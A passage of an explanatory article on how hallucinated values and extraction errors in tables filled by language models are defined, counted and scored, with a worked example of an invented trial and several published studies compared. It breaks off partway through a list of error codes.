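# Hallucinated values and extraction errors in tables written by language models: definitions, expert measurement and severity

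## Structured summaries and how they are scored

A structured summary is a table or form with fixed fields that a language model fills in from one or more documents. Whoever sets up the table chooses the fields beforehand (such as country, number of patients and mean age) and gives the model a document, called the source, to take the values from. Each cell represents one field for one document and either holds a value or is empty. *Structuring the Unstructured* (Deng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a table more formally as a set of rows, a set of columns, a caption, and a function that assigns a data entry to each cell. The definition does not require the entry to come from the source.

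Evidence tables for systematic reviews are a well-studied use of structured summaries. A systematic review collects the studies on a question, such as whether a drug relieves pain, and compares or pools their results. Reviewers need the same facts about every study in the same columns: who took part, what treatment they received, what the comparison was and which outcomes the researchers measured. In *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 117 publications on automating the extraction of these facts, with searches up to September 2024. Large language models appeared in 17 of the publications, and 20 of the 117 described structured summaries as their output.

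Newer tools cover more of the work. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *ReviewPilot*, which screens papers, fills the table and attaches a quotation to each value. In *EviStreams* (2026), a tool for medical reviews, a model pre-fills the fields and human reviewers check them. The reviewers cannot see each other's entries, but they all see the model's pre-fill, so a plausible wrong value can mislead them all.

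Models can also fill in clinical summaries from the notes in a patient's record. A discharge summary, for example, often has fixed sections for diagnosis, medication, test results and follow-up. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography Reports?* (2026) covers a narrower task of the same kind. Models were given reports of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and extracted for each artery a measure of how far a narrowing restricts blood flow, if the report contained one. The researchers considered it worse to introduce a value that is absent from the report than to miss one that is there.

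Recent models still get such tables wrong. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to fill an evidence table from one cancer trial in a single pass. Eight of the twelve expected rows contained at least one error, and two were missing. A multi-agent system running on the same model got the whole table right. The researchers chose this example to illustrate failure, so these counts are not an error rate.

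### Why a filled cell does not reveal its origin

A cell containing "45" looks the same whether the model copied the right number, copied the wrong one or made up a number that fits the column. Language models produce text that is likely in its context, so a made-up mean age will usually be believable and in the right format.

Checks on format catch few extraction errors. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models filled fixed fields from PDF files. The models were leading systems around the start of 2026 and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of the five document types, 90 per cent of the outputs had a valid structure, but the pass rate for their content was 12.5 per cent.

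Asking the model for its evidence helps more. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, describe two systems, one at Bayer and one at Roche, that fill tables from old reports of animal studies. Each value comes with the text behind it, the page number and the section, so human checkers don't have to search for them. But someone still has to read the source, because a quotation may not support the value it accompanies. ReviewPilot labels a value "verified" once software has found the quoted words in the paper, and Xue and colleagues warn that this shows only that the words are there, not that they support the value. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), a small model searched research papers for the simulation parameters they reported. In 30 instances (5.7 per cent) it marked a parameter as reported but attached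 a quotation explicitly stating the opposite.

### The older terms: intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

A wrong value is an incorrect extraction if it comes from misreading, misplacing or miscopying something in the source, and a hallucinated value if it has no basis in the source. Studies define hallucinated values differently. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) uses the term for a value given where the reference table is empty, while *Problem Solved?* (2025) uses it for a value not present in the document.

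The earlier terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination come from research on prose. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), "hallucination" first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence, and summarisation researchers then adopted a related notion. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided hallucinations by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from the document. Paraphrases and sound inferences count as neither.

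One of their examples is a news article about the contest for mayor of London, in which Sadiq Khan appears as a likely candidate. One system's summary called Khan the "former London mayor". They classed this error as intrinsic because both the name and the office occur in the article. Another summary gave the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but extrinsic, because the article never mentions the year. Correct additions like this were rare. Human annotators checked summaries of 500 articles, found hallucinations in more than 70 per cent of the summaries, and judged over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations to be false. The systems dated from 2017 to 2019, so these rates are of historical interest only.

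*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) redefined both terms. An intrinsic hallucination became output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one became output that the source can neither support nor contradict. This is now the standard wording, but it classifies some errors differently from the 2020 definition. The article on the mayoral contest seems neither to confirm nor to rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so the same phrase would move from intrinsic to extrinsic under the 2022 wording. *HalluLens* (2025) instead defined extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. "Extrinsic" can mean three different things depending on the paper, which makes it an awkward label for a wrong cell in a table.

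### True and false positives and negatives

The usual way to score a structured summary ignores the origin of a wrong value altogether. An evaluator compares the model's table, cell by cell, with a reference table, which people have usually made by reading the same documents. The comparison produces four counts:

- **True positive (TP):** the model's value matches the value in the reference table.
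- **False positive (FP):** the model's value does not match the reference table, whatever the reason. This includes any value in a cell that the reference table leaves empty.
- **False negative (FN):** the reference table has a value that the model's table lacks. The model may have left the cell empty (an omission) or put something else there.
- **True negative (TN):** both tables leave the cell empty. For an unanswerable field, one for which the source gives no value, this is the right result.

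A wrong value in a field that has an answer counts twice, as a false positive because the model entered it and as a false negative because the right value is missing.

This scheme is older than language models. For the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of tests of text-extraction software in the early 1990s, people wrote answer keys and a scoring program compared each system's output with them. Chinchor's *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* (1991) listed correct, partially correct, incorrect, spurious and missing answers, plus "noncommittal" for cells blank in both the key and the output. An answer was "incorrect" if the key had a value and the system gave a wrong one, and "spurious" if the system gave a value where the key was blank.

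Evaluators decide what counts as a match. The conferences gave half credit for a near match, while Vieira-Vieira and colleagues gave full credit, counting "Oral" as a true positive when the reference value was "Oral Gavage".

### Precision, recall and F1

Three scores follow from the counts.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's values that are right, and recall is the share of the reference values that the model extracted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower figure when they differ. Precision and recall of 0.5 each give an F1 of 0.5, while 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.32. F1 also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Schmidt and colleagues found that precision, recall and F1 were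 the most widely used measures in their field.

Precision and recall can differ widely for the same field. When the Bayer system, which ran on GPT-5.4, extracted the country of the animal supplier, recall was 35.5 per cent and precision was 93.4 per cent, because the system often left that cell empty but was usually right when it filled it. For the method of anaesthesia, which many of the reports did not mention, precision was 32.5 per cent, so about two in three of the values it entered failed to match the reference. The mean F1 across all 44 fields was 95.6 per cent, which does not reveal these weak fields. Other evaluators pool counts instead of averaging scores. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, added up each field's counts over all records before dividing.

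True negatives appear in none of the three formulas. In *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* (1993), Chinchor and Sundheim defended leaving them out because an immature system that filled few fields would otherwise get credit for its blanks. Counting fields left blank in both the output and the answer key as correct in their error measure would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on one of the previous year's test sets. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) also excludes true negatives, because a cell that is empty in both tables offers little evidence that extraction works. A model therefore gets no credit for correctly leaving an unanswerable field empty, although it loses precision if it fills one.

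Neither precision nor F1 can separate made-up values from misread ones, because both count as false positives and lower precision equally. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025), for example, explicitly counts both hallucinations of non-existent data and incorrectly extracted data as false positives. People sometimes call an incorrect extraction a "precision error" to distinguish it from a hallucination, which is misleading because both reduce precision.

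### A worked example

The following trial is invented. Its investigators randomised 120 patients in Denmark, 61 to a drug and 59 to placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with follow-up at 24 weeks, and the primary outcome was a pain score. The patients' mean age was 54. There were 9 withdrawals and 7 serious adverse events. The trial report omits who funded the trial and whether it was blinded, meaning that patients and staff did not know who received the drug.

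A model fills ten cells from this report. The reference table agrees with the report throughout.

| Field | Reference table | Model's table | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 120 | 120 | TP |
| Patients in drug arm | 61 | 59 | FP and FN |
| Country | Denmark | Denmark | TP |
| Length of treatment | 12 weeks | 24 weeks | FP and FN |
| Primary outcome | pain score | pain score | TP |
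| Mean age | 54 | 45 | FP and FN |
| Withdrawals | 9 | 9 | TP |
| Serious adverse events | 7 | (empty) | FN |
| Funder | (empty) | industry | FP |
| Blinding | (empty) | (empty) | TN |

The report does not contain the figure 45 or the word "industry". It does contain 59, the size of the placebo arm, and 24, the time of follow-up, but the table has no fields for those.

The model entered eight values, of which four are right, so precision is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The reference table also holds eight values, and the model got four of them right, so recall is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, and F1 is 0.5 too. The funder adds a false positive but no false negative, because the reference table has no value there. The empty cell for adverse events adds only a false negative, because the model entered no value.

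These figures depend on the counting rules above, and not everyone uses them. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues count a wrong value as a false positive only and reserve false negatives for empty cells. *A Generative AI–Based Technical Data Extraction Tool for IoT Application Systems* has the same rule. Xue and colleagues count a wrong value twice, but for three of their five fields they also treat a cell that is empty in both tables as a true positive. Applied to the invented trial, the rules give different scores for the same ten cells:

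| Counting rule | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value counts as FP and FN; shared blanks ignored | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong value counts as FP only; shared blanks ignored | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Wrong value counts as FP and FN; shared blanks count as TP | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Recall changes most, because under the second rule a wrong value never lowers it. This helps to explain a result from the Roche system, which ran on GPT-4.1. For the anaesthetic used before blood collection, recall was 100 per cent and precision 73 per cent. The recall figure means that the system always filled in the cell when the human curators had found a value, but the value it entered was not necessarily correct.

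*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents unrelated to the one of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues, uses another variant. It includes every single-value field in the denominator of both precision and recall and gives credit for a correct blank. The invented table would score 5 out of 10 on each, the same 0.5 as under the first rule but from different counts. A reader could convert one convention into another with the raw counts, but 99 of the 117 publications that Schmidt and colleagues reviewed did not report them.

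## Rules for telling a hallucinated value from an incorrect extraction

To count a model's hallucinations, an evaluator needs a rule for separating them from its other wrong values. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) did not use one in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each fill 384 fields from eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients, and graded wrong values, misread instructions and hallucinations all as "incorrect". GPT-5.2 got 25 fields wrong outright and Gemini 3 Pro got 21, but the grades do not show how many of these values the models made up.

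Evaluators who do separate the two kinds of error use at least four rules, and the rules disagree about quite ordinary cases.

### The broad rule

Under the broad rule, a value is a hallucination if the source does not support it as the value of its field. The evaluator needs the value, a definition of the field and the source, but no reference table.

Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*. They had GPT-4o fill 36 fields from each of ten leaflets for medicines registered in Austria, and classed unsupported content as "false information". In early tests, the model gave dosage instructions for age groups the leaflet did not mention. Telling the model to answer "None" when the leaflet lacked the information reduced the problem. Their rule is slightly narrower than the broad rule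 because they had a separate class for real information that the model put in the wrong group.

The broad rule barely distinguishes hallucinated values from incorrect extractions. If a model takes a figure from the wrong treatment arm and reports it as the size of the drug arm, the paper doesn't support that value, so it counts as a hallucination along with figures the model made up. If the reference table is correct and complete, the number of hallucinations equals the number of false positives. The share of the model's values that are hallucinations is then 1 − precision, which adds no information if the evaluator already reports precision.

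Evaluators sometimes state a narrow rule but apply a broader one. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested GPT-4o and Elicit, a commercial tool for literature reviews, on 30 papers in July 2024. They prefer the word "confabulation" and define it as output with no basis in the data that the model received. They reported seven confabulations in 180 extractions. Five included a value that appears nowhere in the paper. Another was a real value under the wrong label, and the last was the right type of calculation applied to the wrong numbers. These two had a basis in the paper, so the count should be five under the stated definition.

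### The absence rule

Under the stricter absence rule, a value is a hallucination only if it comes from nowhere in the document. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) used this rule at the UK Health Security Agency in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, where reviewers reserved the label for invented data "not from anywhere in the source article". They found 2 hallucinations in 173 fields filled by Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model.

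The evaluator needs the value and the whole source, including tables and footnotes, because a single relevant passage is enough to rule out hallucination. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct value. Simmons and colleagues also have a category called "not stated in article", for fields that the article does not answer directly. If the model fills such a field with wrong data from another part of the article, they put the error in that category rather than under hallucination.

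It can be hard to establish that a value has no source in the document. Small whole numbers occur in almost every research paper, so a made-up "12" will often have a match by chance. A value can also come from the document without appearing in it, as when the model adds two figures together.

### The no-answer rule

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 summarise clinicians' notes. They define a hallucination as fabricated information that is not in the note, and an inaccuracy as information that is not factual or that the note contradicts. These definitions overlap. If a note gives a patient's age as 54 and the summary gives it as 45, the error fits both definitions, because the figure 45 is not in the note and the note contradicts it.

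They settle such cases by adding that, for an error to be a hallucination and not an inaccuracy, "its correct value must not be present in the original text". The evaluator therefore checks whether the source contains the correct value for the field. If it does, any wrong value is an inaccuracy, however strange. If a model gave "Atlantis" as the country of the invented trial, the error would be an inaccuracy, because the trial report gives the country as Denmark. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model makes things up will miss many invented values under this rule.

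The condition is also hard to apply to events that did not happen. Reviewers in the same study classed a false statement that a patient had received a nitro spray as a hallucination. They classed another false statement, about a dose of acetaminophen that a clinician had ordered but the patient never got, as an inaccuracy, presumably because the note recorded the order. In both cases the correct entry was that the patient had not received the drug, which a note may not record.

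### The empty-cell rule

Under the empty-cell rule, a value is a hallucination if that cell is empty in the reference table. A program can apply the rule by comparing the model's table with the reference table, without opening the source. Ferguson and colleagues use this rule in *ExtractBench*, their benchmark for filling fixed fields from PDF files.

The benchmark contains 35 documents of five types: company financial filings, credit agreements, research papers, CVs and sports results. They total 2,076 pages. Three annotators spent about 68 hours preparing the reference answers, which contain 12,867 values. The answers went through a second check for accuracy, but the paper gives no figures for agreement between annotators. Each field has its own matching rule. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by a small margin, and another model judges whether two pieces of free text mean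 the same thing.

The scoring program distinguishes three states for a field:

- **Present:** the field holds a value.
- **Null:** the field is there and explicitly empty.
- **Missing:** the field does not appear in the output at all.

If the reference has a value and the field is missing from the output, the error is an omission. If the reference is null and the output has a value, the error is a hallucination. If both have values but the values do not match, the error is an incorrect extraction. Distinguishing null from missing is useful because a model that writes "null" has addressed the field, whereas a missing field may only mean that the output ended early.

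*ExtractBench* also gives a second definition in its general discussion, where a hallucination is a value absent from the source (the absence rule). The scoring program never checks whether a value is absent from the source. It treats a null in the reference as meaning that the source has no value for that field, and it does not look for made-up values in fields that have an answer.

The main results mostly reflect a different kind of failure, which is output with an invalid structure. Six models each attempted all 35 documents, and only 107 of the 210 outputs were valid. Invalid outputs scored zero on every field, so only 4.6 per cent of the 18,516 field checks passed. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 6.9 per cent. The company filings, with their 369 fields, account for 84 per cent of the checks, and no model produced a valid output for any of them. Without the filings, 28 per cent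 of checks passed. Both Claude models also scored zero on all ten credit agreements because of a limit on PDF length. In the valid outputs, 72.9 per cent of fields passed, but according to the paper these tended to be for the easier documents.

Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the test with the providers' own settings for forcing output into a required structure. The number of valid outputs fell to 77, partly because every provider's system rejected the form for CVs. The paper defines hallucination carefully but reports pass rates rather than hallucination rates, and these do not separate hallucinations from omissions, misreadings and unusable files.

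### The invented trial under the four rules

In the previous section's invented trial, four of the model's eight values were wrong. Two of them, the 59 patients and the 24 weeks, are real figures from the trial report that the model put in the wrong fields. The four rules classify the wrong values as follows.

| Wrong value | Source gives | Broad rule | Absence rule | No-answer rule | Empty-cell rule |
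|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 patients in drug arm | 61 | yes | no | no | no |
| 24 weeks of treatment | 12 weeks | yes | no | no | no |
| Mean age 45 | 54 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Funder: industry | nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Hallucinations** | | **4** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

The hallucination rate is 50, 25 or 12.5 per cent of the eight values, depending on the rule. Precision is 0.5 under every rule.

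Each of these verdicts depends only on whether the source contains an answer for the field and whether the wrong value comes from anywhere in the source.

| | Value comes from the source | Value does not come from the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Source answers the field** | Hallucination under the broad rule only (59; 24 weeks) | Hallucination under the broad and absence rules (45) |
| **Source does not answer the field** | Hallucination under the broad, no-answer and empty-cell rules | Hallucination under all four rules (industry) |

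The trial has no example for the lower left cell, so suppose the table also had a field for the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects. The report does not give this number, and the model enters 7, which is the number of serious adverse events. This is not a hallucination under the absence rule, because the figure appears in the report, but it is one under the no-answer and empty-cell rules, because the cell should have been left empty.

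With this ninth value, the four counts become 5, 2, 2 and 2. The three narrower rules now each count two hallucinations, but not always the same two. The absence rule counts 45 and "industry", while the other two count "industry" and 7. Two evaluators could therefore report the same hallucination rate for the same table and agree on only one of the hallucinated values.

*Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* defines hallucination in two ways. It compares how well twelve versions of extraction tools, many running on older open models such as Llama 2 13B, find band gaps in 200 papers. A band gap is an energy that determines how well a material conducts electricity, and 163 of the papers did not report one. The study's list of error types has 265 hallucinations, defined as cases where the material or the value is absent from the source paper, and a separate class of 461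 values that do occur in the source paper but are not band gaps. Elsewhere, the text describes hallucination as extracting data where none was present. If a tool takes some other energy from a paper with no band gap in it, the error is a wrong value under the first definition and a hallucination under the second. The published totals don't show how many of the 461 errors are of this kind.

### When the no-answer and empty-cell rules part

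The no-answer and empty-cell rules give the same result for the trial because its reference table is empty exactly where the report gives no value. The rules would give different results if the table had an empty cell for a value that the report gives, or a filled cell for one that it doesn't.

A reference cell may be empty even though the source has an answer. If the person who made the reference table had overlooked the 7 serious adverse events and the model had found them, the model's correct value would be a hallucination under the empty-cell rule but not an error under the no-answer rule.

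The reference table may also hold a value that the source lacks. For example, someone might have looked up the funder in a public register of trials and entered "charity". The model's answer, "industry", would be an ordinary wrong value under the empty-cell rule because the reference cell is filled, but a hallucination under the no-answer rule because the trial report does not name the funder. Evaluators using the empty-cell rule should therefore check that the reference table comes from the same document that the model received.

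### Hard cases

The trial was designed to give clear answers. Real errors are harder to classify, and for some of them the classification depends on how literally the evaluator reads the rule. The examples below use the same trial, with a reference table made from the report alone.

| Case | Example | Broad rule | Absence rule | No-answer rule | Empty-cell rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped digits | 45 for 54 | yes | yes | no | no |
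| Figure from the wrong arm | 59 for 61 | yes | no | no | no |
| Correct calculation | 111 patients completed the trial (120 − 9) | no | only if read literally | no | only if the reference cell is empty |
| Correct unit conversion | 84 days for 12 weeks | no | only if read literally | no | no |
| True fact from background knowledge | the real funder, which the report omits | yes | yes | yes | yes |
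| Value copied from an example in the prompt | 45, because the example had a mean age of 45 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Filled-in redaction | an age that someone had blacked out | yes | yes | yes | depends on which version the reference-maker read |

**Swapped digits.** The model most likely produced 45 by miscopying 54, which would make 45 an incorrect extraction. But 45 is also a plausible mean age, so the model may have made it up. An evaluator could exempt recognisable slips from the absence rule, but would then have to guess each time how the model arrived at the number.

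In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) classify a value from the wrong treatment group as "incorrect data", along with values from the wrong population, outcome or time point. Their "fabricated data" category is less helpful, because they define it as false data that count as hallucinations without saying what a hallucination is.

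Errors of this type may well outnumber inventions. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) customized ChatGPT, described as version 3.5, to fill evidence tables. They tested it on 20 papers from two systematic reviews, and it agreed with the human reviewer on about 91 per cent of fields in one review and 89 per cent in the other. Its most common error was omission, writing "not specified" when the paper contained the information. When it inserted something wrong, it had usually taken the data from another part of the paper. In several cases, it gave the number of participants at the start of the study as the number at follow-up.

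All those misplaced figures are hallucinations under the broad rule, but none are under the absence rule. Sercombe and colleagues found only a few errors that resembled hallucination. Their example is a randomised trial that the model described as a pre-post study (one that compares the same people before and after a treatment). Whether this is a hallucination is debatable. The paper presumably gave the correct design, so the error would be an inaccuracy under the no-answer rule. Under the absence rule, its classification would depend on whether the paper described anything as a pre-post comparison. Sercombe and colleagues summarised the errors in words and gave no counts, so their result supports a general tendency but not a rate.

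**Calculated values.** The trial report does not state that 111 patients completed the trial, but a reader can calculate this from the 120 patients and 9 withdrawals. Read strictly, the absence rule would classify this correct value as a hallucination, which is not its purpose. If the model subtracts incorrectly and enters 112, a strict reading of the no-answer rule would also classify the error as a hallucination, because the correct value is not printed in the report. Evaluators can fix both rules by treating a value as present if a reader could derive it from the source, and they should state this in the methods.

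A correct unit conversion should be harmless, as long as the program or person comparing the tables treats 84 days and 12 weeks as equal. Wrong units are harder to classify. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* puts them in a separate class with 40 cases, and gives the example of "100 meV" recorded as "100 eV", a thousandfold error. The number is real but the model has attached the wrong unit to it, so this fits the definition of an incorrect extraction.

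**True facts from background knowledge.** A model may have learned during training who funded a well-known trial. If it enters the right funder although the report omits it, the value is true but still a hallucination under all four rules, because none of them depends on whether a value is true in the world. Nobody can confirm the value from the report, and the model will appear just as confident when its background knowledge is wrong. The classification can still seem perverse to a review team, since the value may be exactly the information they wanted.

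**Values copied from the prompt.** When a prompt includes worked examples, the model sometimes copies a value from one of them into its output. An evaluator could trace the value to the prompt, but it did not come from the source, so it is a hallucination under the absence rule. The user can fix it by changing the examples.

**Filled-in redactions.** The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes that Williams and colleagues used, and this also blanked out some medical content. GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps, for instance with "headache". These additions made up 15 of the 48 hallucinations in its summaries, the largest group. They are correctly classed as hallucinations because the right value was not in the text the model received. But ordinary clinical notes do not have such gaps, so part of the hallucination count is due to the redacted notes used in the test.

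### Forty-nine alloy compositions

The largest gap between label and content appears in a study of alloys, *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models*. Kamatchi Sundaram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, to build a database from 10,829 papers on high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in substantial amounts. In the first stage, the models read abstracts and experimental sections and recorded each alloy's composition, its processing and the properties studied. For each paragraph, the software gave the models the five most similar worked examples from a collection prepared by experts.

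To test this stage, the researchers compared its output for 85 papers with the tables in a published review article. Precision was 0.80, recall 0.86 and F1 0.83. They also reported 49 hallucinations, all of them errors in composition:

- In 15 cases the model made a wrong substitution of one element for another.
- In 29 cases it got the proportions wrong, through faulty arithmetic or because the paper reported them in an unusual way.
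- In 5 cases it included elements that do not occur in the source, often under the influence of the worked examples.

The three groups add up to 49, so they do not overlap, although the paper calls the last one "a small subset". Ten of the cases, apparently out of all 49, correspond to incorrect compositions already in the review article, and the rest match nothing in it.

In one of the paper's examples, the source sentence describes alloys with the formula Alx(CoCrCuFeMnNiTiV), where x is 11.1, 20 or 80 per cent of the atoms. The model has to give aluminium its share and divide the remainder equally among the other eight elements. Each of the eight gets (100 − 20) / 8 = 10 per cent for x = 20 and (100 − 80) / 8 = 2.5 per cent for x = 80, and neither result appears in the sentence.

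In the other example, the source sentence starts from the alloy CoCrFeMnNi and lists several replacements, including molybdenum for chromium. The model produced CoCrMnMoNi, in which molybdenum has replaced iron. Every element in that formula occurs in the source sentence, but the alloy itself does not.

The number of the 49 that still count as hallucinations depends on the rule and on whether "value" means the whole formula or the information that went into it.

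| Rule | Lowest reasonable count | Highest reasonable count |
|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | 49 | 49 |
| Absence rule | 5 | 49 |
| No-answer rule | probably 0 | unknown |
| Empty-cell rule | 0 | 39 |

All 49 formulas are hallucinations under the broad rule, since the source supports none of them. The 5 that contain elements absent from the paper also clearly qualify under the absence rule. The 15 substitutions and 29 wrong proportions combine elements from the paper incorrectly, so a reviewer who asks where the information came from would call them incorrect extractions. A reviewer who requires the complete formula to appear in the text could count all 49 as hallucinations.

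Under the no-answer rule, probably none of the errors count as hallucinations, because the papers described the alloys and a careful reader could have worked out the right compositions. If the correct formula has to appear in print, some of the errors count as hallucinations again, but the paper does not report how many.

The empty-cell rule is harder to apply to a table with one row per alloy than to the invented trial, because a wrong composition creates a row that the reference table lacks instead of filling an empty cell. *ExtractBench* treats unmatched items in a list as "potential hallucinations", which would include the 39 compositions without a counterpart in the review article. An evaluator who looks only for empty cells in matching rows would count none of them.

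The second stage of the same project extracted numerical properties from tables, and the researchers reported 32 hallucinations. Twenty-eight came from unusual ways of writing compositions, such as Ti-6Al-4V, two from matching a measurement with the wrong experimental conditions, and two from misread units. Nothing in this breakdown suggests that the model invented a value. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* puts errors like the misread units in a separate class.

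Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues accurately blame arithmetic and multi-step reasoning in their discussion, but calling the errors hallucinations is misleading. Their 49 hallucinations, compared with the 2 that Simmons and colleagues found, don't show that GPT-4o invents far more than Llama 3. Under the rule that Simmons and colleagues used, the alloy count could be as low as 5, and the two studies also differ in task and number of values. The errors also need different remedies. A calculator or a program for handling chemical formulas would help with most of the 49 errors, but it wouldn't stop a model from making up a funder.

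### Searching the source for the value

A program can search a long document for a value, which is tedious to do by hand. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) gave 14 open models short transcripts of natural speech and asked them to return the exact phrases that express emotion. Their program converted each phrase and the transcript to lower case, removed the punctuation, and counted the phrase as hallucinated if it did not occur word for word in the transcript. The hallucination rate was the share of a model's returned phrases that counted as hallucinated.

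The highest rates came from small models. When the task was to list phrases from a single sentence, the rate was 16.3 per cent for Phi-4-mini, 15.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. Rates were 5 per cent or lower when models had to repeat the whole passage and mark the phrases in it, but the researchers tested only the larger models on that task.

Searching for the exact string suits this task because the models were told to copy from the transcript, so a phrase that differs by one word is a failure even if it means the same. Structured summaries rarely require exact copying. Someone filling a table is supposed to shorten, standardise and sometimes calculate, so the same search will reject some correct values that were reworded or calculated, and accept some wrong values that happen to appear elsewhere in the source.

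Correct values can also fail the search. If the trial report mentioned three hospitals in Copenhagen and never named the country, "Denmark" would count as hallucinated. The same would happen to 84 days converted from 12 weeks, to 111 patients who completed the trial, and to "54" if the report spelled the number out. In the alloy study, the correct composition for x = 20 would fail because the paper gives only the general formula.

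The absence rule, in any form, passes values that appear in the source but are entered in the wrong fields. The figures 59 and 24 are both in the trial report, so the search finds them. The automatic version also accepts matches that a person would dismiss at once. The made-up age of 45 would pass if the report cited an article starting on page 45. Removing punctuation can also hide a tenfold error, because 5.4 becomes 54 if the program deletes the decimal point.

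A string search works better on supporting quotations, such as those that ReviewPilot checks, because the model is supposed to copy them, as in *SEER*, so a failed search is evidence of an error. For the values themselves, a string search is best used to choose which cells a person checks first.

### What each rule is good for

The broad rule suits tables in which any unsupported value is unacceptable, whatever its origin. Patient information is one example, because a dose from the wrong age group can do as much harm as an invented one. "Unsupported values" would be a better name for the result than "hallucinations".

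The absence rule comes closest to the everyday question of whether the model makes things up. It also helps in planning checks, because made-up values and values taken from the wrong place need different checks. A reviewer who searches the document for a made-up figure will often find nothing and become suspicious, but a search for 59 will find a match, and the reviewer has to read the surrounding sentence to notice that the figure belongs to the placebo arm.

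The no-answer rule measures whether a model leaves a cell empty when it should. This is the right measure for clinical notes and other documents that often lack the information a form requires. The empty-cell rule measures the same thing for thousands of cells at a time, provided that somebody has confirmed that the source lacks the values left blank in the reference table. Neither rule is suited to estimating how much a model invents overall, because both ignore made-up values in fields whose correct values are in the source.

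An evaluator can use more than one rule. For each wrong value, a reviewer with the source open can record whether the source answers the field and whether the value comes from the source. Together with the reference table, these two facts are enough to calculate the count under any of the four rules, and readers who prefer a different definition can use them to calculate their own count.

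## Disagreements with the reference table that are not hallucinations

A model's value can be sound even if it differs from the reference table. The field may allow more than one good answer, or the reference table may be wrong or missing a true value. Each of these mismatches still counts as a false positive.

The invented trial can illustrate all three, with a few changes to its fields and reference table. The model's value is correct in every row.

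| Reason for the mismatch | Field | Reference table | Model's table | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field allows two answers | Number of patients | 120 | 111 | FP and FN |
| The reference lacks a true value | Serious adverse events | (empty) | 7 | FP |
| The reference is wrong | Mean age | 45 | 54 | FP and FN |

The investigators randomised 120 patients and 111 completed the trial, so a field labelled only "Number of patients" could hold either figure. In the other two rows, we assume that the person who made the reference table overlooked the adverse events and swapped the digits of the age.

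### Fields with more than one good answer

In *Hallucination vs interpretation*, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) examined how often a model and a human reviewer give different answers that are both defensible. They started from a published review of artificial intelligence in medical education, whose authors had answered 17 questions about each of 187 papers. Language models then answered the same questions, giving 3,179 pairs of answers.

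Anyone can look up the answers to some of the questions, such as the paper's title and country, but other questions need judgement. Two examples are the paper's place on the SAMR scale and its Kirkpatrick level. The SAMR scale runs from using technology as a direct substitute for an older method to using it for an entirely new task. The Kirkpatrick level describes what a study of training measured, from the participants' reactions up to results for the whole organisation.

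For each question, the model first had to find relevant quotations in the paper, then explain how they bear on the question, and only then answer. The error analysis used the answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They disagreed with the human answers in 769 cases (24.2 per cent). The researchers compared both answers in each of these pairs with the paper itself, separately and without comparing them with each other, and sorted the errors into five codes:

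- **Omission:** the answer misses a major element that the paper contains.
- **Major misclassification:** the answer puts the paper in the wrong category.
- **Factual lapse:** the answer asserts that the paper states something it does not state.
- **Specificity deficit:** the answer is right as far as it goes, but incomplete or too general.
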